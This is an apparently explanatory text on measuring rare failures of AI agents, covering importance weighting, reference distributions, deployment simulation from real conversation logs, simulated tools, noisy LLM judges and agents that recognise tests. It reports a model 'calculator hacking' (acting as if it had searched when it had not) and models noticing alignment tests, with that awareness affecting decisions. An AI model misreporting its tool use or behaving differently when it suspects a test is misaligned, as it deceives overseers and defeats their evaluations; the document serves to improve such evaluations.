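Importance weights correct for the tester's choice of cases but not for a wrong reference distribution, because q cancels in the identity behind them and p stays. If p differs from the distribution of cases in real use, the weighted average still converges to the frequency of misses under p, and running more cases doesn't correct this. The standard error doesn't reveal the mistake, because it only measures how much the estimate would vary with new draws.

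Each weight is proportional to p, so if p understates a situation tenfold, that situation's contribution also shrinks tenfold. In the running example, unusual tasks make up 10% of real use. Suppose the tester's records put them at 1%:

| | Correct share | Understated share |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual tasks | 10% | 1% |
| Frequency of misses in unusual tasks | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Frequency of all misses, m | 0.00095 | 0.00055 |
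| Frequency of harmful mispredictions, e | 0.0059 | 0.0015 |
| Miss rate, r | 16% | 37% |

The agent looks safer than it is, since m falls by more than 40%, while its uncertainty signal looks much worse.

### Building the distribution from recorded traffic

In their lane-change study, Zhao and colleagues fitted curves to the reciprocals of the recorded gaps and times to collision, which puts the dangerous cases in the tail. Their software compared 17 types of curve, scoring each on fit with a penalty for extra parameters. For the reciprocal of the time to collision, the scores of an exponential curve and a Pareto curve differed by only 0.23%, and Zhao and colleagues chose the exponential for simplicity.

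Two such curves can agree about ordinary traffic and disagree about dangerous traffic. The table compares an exponential curve with a Pareto curve that has the same mean and a slightly heavier tail (a shape parameter of 0.1, chosen for illustration):

| Value exceeded | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| The mean | 37% | 35% |
| 3 times the mean | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| 10 times the mean | 0.005% | 0.057% |

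At ten times the mean, the probabilities differ by a factor of about 12, and so would the weights of any crashes there. The score is a poor guide to this region because few of the recorded lane changes fall in it. But the search for crashes skewed the proposal mainly towards short times to collision, so the estimated crash rate depends heavily on this part of the curve.

O'Kelly and colleagues learned driving styles from videos of highway traffic in Emeryville, California. They trained one neural network to drive and another to distinguish its driving from the recordings, and rewarded the first when the second failed to distinguish the two. They assumed, rather than learned, the distributions of the cars' starting positions and speeds. Every car started at between 10 and 20 metres per second, so a stationary car at the start had a reference probability of zero, and any crash that required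 one would have a weight of zero.

The recordings also show people driving among other people, so they don't show how drivers would react to an automated car. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the crash probability is meaningful only to the extent that the reference distribution can be estimated. Their search can still find dangerous situations when that distribution is wrong.

### How many records the tail needs

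Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied how missing tail data affects a rare-event estimate. They estimated the probability, about 1 in 100,000, that a sum of independent random inputs exceeds a high threshold. Then they cut off the top 0.1% of each input's distribution. When the inputs had heavy tails, the estimate lost nearly all of the true probability, because a single extreme input usually causes the event and the cut removes those inputs. The estimate lost much less when the inputs had light tails, because many moderately high values together cause the event.

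They also replaced the true distribution with a set of recorded values. For sums of ten light-tailed inputs, 1,000 records were enough for the middle half of the estimates to include the true value. With heavy tails, the middle half was still below the true value at 100,000 records. Bootstrap intervals, which measure uncertainty by resampling the records, greatly understated the error because resampling can't produce extremes missing from the records. Fitting a curve to the tail helped somewhat but could add bias. For heavy tails, the most dependable remedy was to collect many more records than one divided by the probability being estimated.

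Deleting live data through a disguised link probably resembles the heavy-tailed case, because one unusual feature can cause the harm by itself. If such links occur once in a million tasks, the tester needs several million recorded tasks to know how common they are. A company with extensive logs may already have that many.

### Replaying real conversations

A log of real use can also serve directly as the reference distribution, with no fitted curve. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release:

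1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Have another model, the judge, label the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool results or producing disallowed sexual content.
4. Use the share of responses with each label as the forecast.
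5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations and compare the rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the final forecasts after its release but before looking at the real rates. They studied the earlier releases in retrospect. The data excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so the forecasts describe only part of real use.

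The main comparison was between deployment simulation and prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the categories that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the adversarially selected prompts predicted 7 (54%). The gap was smaller when small changes were included, with deployment simulation correct on 20 of 27 and the adversarially selected prompts on 16.

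OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. But on GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

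Dividing two such forecasts to get a miss rate can compound their errors. If the forecast of m is too high by a factor of 1.5 and the forecast of e is too low by a factor of 1.5, a true miss rate of 20% would be estimated as 45%.

### Errors from the environment and from changing use

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

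To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own release. The model and the kind of conversation were the same as in real use, so any difference between the rates in this rerun and the real rates must come from the test environment. The difference between the rerun and the original forecast shows the effect of using conversations with an older model. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated responses in the test and the software in real use, which they have since fixed.

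The two errors can also cancel out. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast is correct by luck and may fail for the next model. Real use also changes during a release. The typical rate varied more within one release than from one release to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations.

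Outside testers don't have these logs, so the study also used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat estimates correctly showed which would misbehave less, while guessing would be right half the time. Even old conversations are closer to real use than RareTrap's artificial prompts. For those prompts, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* reports that a different prompt distribution could change an estimate up to a hundredfold.

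### Failures too rare for the log

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues propose using stratified sampling to make misbehaviour more common in the test, then correcting for the bias.

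A log makes the correction easy, because each of K recorded conversations has a reference probability of 1/K. Oversampling risky conversations reduces the work of generating and judging responses, but not the number of conversations the log must contain. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 10 million conversations, a log of 100 million contains about ten examples to oversample, while a log of one million probably contains none.

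If the situation is common but the model rarely fails in it, the smaller log is enough, because the tester can generate many responses to each conversation. Neither approach helps with a new tool that appears in no recorded conversation.

### Simulating the agent's tools

An agent's next action depends on what its tools return, and a conversation log doesn't contain the files and services behind those tools. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the very damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with its coding agent, Codex, and gave the simulating model:

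- the original session, so that a repeated command could return the same result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no outside connection
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

They tested realism by showing GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asking it to pick the real one. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 also served as the agent, its simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones.

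This is good evidence that a typical session looks realistic, but a miss may depend on one unusual detail. Suppose the simulator makes a mistake in one session in 1,000, such as describing a link to live data as an ordinary folder. Even if GPT-5.4 spotted every such mistake, the result of the realism test would fall only from 50% to 49.95%.

The simulator may also share the agent's errors. If both wrongly predict that deleting a directory leaves linked data intact, the agent's prediction matches the simulated result, and the test records no harmful misprediction. Suppose a real file system would produce 20 misses and 80 catches, and the simulator shares the agent's error in half of the misses but only a tenth of the catches. The test then records 10 misses and 72 catches, and the measured miss rate falls from 20% to about 12%.

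Such an imbalance is plausible because similar models may share the mistakes that an agent makes with confidence. In the Codex experiment, GPT-5.4 was the original agent, the tool simulator and the judge of realism, and the new agent was GPT-5.5. A shared mistake could therefore have passed the realism test. For file deletions, testers can avoid this problem by running the command on a real copy of the files, including the links, and using a language model to simulate only the services they can't copy.

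### When the judge mislabels safe cases

A judge also has to decide which outcomes were harmful. With a million cases, the judge is usually a language model, and even a small error rate can make false harms outnumber real ones. Suppose one case in 10,000 is a harmful misprediction, and the judge recognises every such case but wrongly marks one safe case in 1,000 as harmful. A million cases then produce 100 real harms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 91% of the recorded harms are false.

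The effect on the miss rate is even worse, because most safe cases don't raise a flag. If the true miss rate is 10% and the signal flags 5% of safe cases, the records look like this:

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Apparent miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real harmful mispredictions | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Safe cases marked as harmful | 50 | 950 | 95% |
| All recorded harms | 140 | 960 | 87% |

A far better signal, with a true miss rate of 1%, would have an apparent miss rate of 86%. The test would mostly measure how often the signal flags safe cases.

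Skewing the tests towards harmful cases reduces the number of harmless cases wrongly marked as harmful, but not their weighted share. In the earlier example of a defensive mixture, the estimated miss rate was 24%, and each of the 1,000 ordinary tasks had a weight of 10. A judge with this error rate has a 63% chance of wrongly marking at least one of those tasks as harmful. One such error raises the estimate to 85% if the task was unflagged and lowers it to 5% if the task was flagged.

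Some judges wrongly flag far fewer than one response in 1,000. In the deployment study, the judge flagged only 0.8 of every 100,000 real GPT-5.2 responses as extremist, so its false-positive rate in this sample can't be much higher than that. But all of those flags could still be wrong. The same judge scored both the forecasts and the real conversations, so the agreement between them doesn't show that its labels were correct.

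### Correcting the judge with human checks

The standard correction uses the judge's two error rates. Let θ be the true share of harmful cases, s the share of harmful cases that the judge recognises, and a the share of safe cases that it wrongly marks. The share it records as harmful is then

R = sθ + a(1 − θ), which gives θ = (R − a)/(s − a).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in the same way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate s and a from cases that people have also labelled. Their confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both the human-labelled sample and the main test. They start with a small pilot sample, then assign more of the human labels to whichever error rate contributes more uncertainty.

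With the numbers above, R is 0.0011, a is 0.001 and s is 1, so the formula recovers the true rate of 1 in 10,000. But if the human checks gave a value of 0.0011 for a, the estimated rate would be zero. According to the variance formula in the paper, the standard error would be about 46% of the true rate even if people had checked a million safe cases. More checks would not bring it below about 33%, because the main test of a million cases contributes that much error on its own.

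The correction also fails if the judge's error rates come from the wrong cases. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models using one shared set of error rates. On biology questions from a standard benchmark, this led to a confident conclusion that the better model was the worse one. For one of the judges, s − a was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In simulations, a large enough difference in s − a between models made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one.

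A miss rate has a similar problem within a single agent. A judge that reads the agent's expressions of doubt may be more likely to mark flagged cases as harmful, so the tester should measure the judge's error rates separately for flagged and unflagged cases.

Fiedler found that another estimator, PPI++, worked better with weak judges. It starts with the harm rate in the human-checked sample and adds λ × (the judge's rate in the full test − the judge's rate in that sample), where λ is chosen to reduce the variance. When harms are rare, however, a small random sample will usually contain none, so the starting rate will be zero.

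Having people check every case that the judge marks as harmful takes much less work. In the example, they would check 1,100 cases, keep the 100 real harms and get the correct miss rate of 10%.

People also need to check some of the cases the judge cleared, because the judge may overlook harm. Suppose the agent's confident account of a deletion misleads the judge in half of the misses. Checking only the recorded harms then gives 5 misses and 90 catches, a miss rate of 5%. This is verification bias again, and the remedy is again to check the riskier cleared cases more often.

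If 10,000 of the cleared cases involve a deletion, checking all of them finds the other 5 misses. Checking a random sample of the remaining cases can reveal harm from other causes. In a weighted test, each confirmed harm counts for its importance weight divided by the chance that a person would check it.

A program can do part of the judging for file deletions by comparing the files before and after each run. People then only have to decide whether the missing files mattered.

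### When the agent recognises a test

Reweighting also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the test as in real use. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests were by asking GPT-5.2 whether each recorded run came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations. For traditional tests, the figure was 98.9% to 100%. Many of these had obvious signs in their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

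Williams and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2's private reasoning mentioned that someone was testing its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but a model that monitored the reasoning judged that such thoughts affected decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the simulated conversations.

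Skewed tests could bring the problem back, because a directory full of disguised links to live data may look like a test to the agent. In the running example, suppose the agent suspects a test in 40% of the unusual tasks, checks every link and predicts the result correctly. The estimate of m falls from 0.00095 to 0.00075, and that of e from 0.0059 to 0.0039. The estimated miss rate rises from 16% to 19%, although the signal hasn't changed. The importance weights can't correct this, because they adjust only for how often each situation occurs, and here the agent's behavior within those situations has changed.

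Unusual tasks taken from real logs should be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. The tester can also have a model label test runs and real runs, as GPT-5.2 did, and compare the results within each kind of task. An overall comparison could mislead, because unusual tasks may look like tests even in real use and the skewed set contains more of them.
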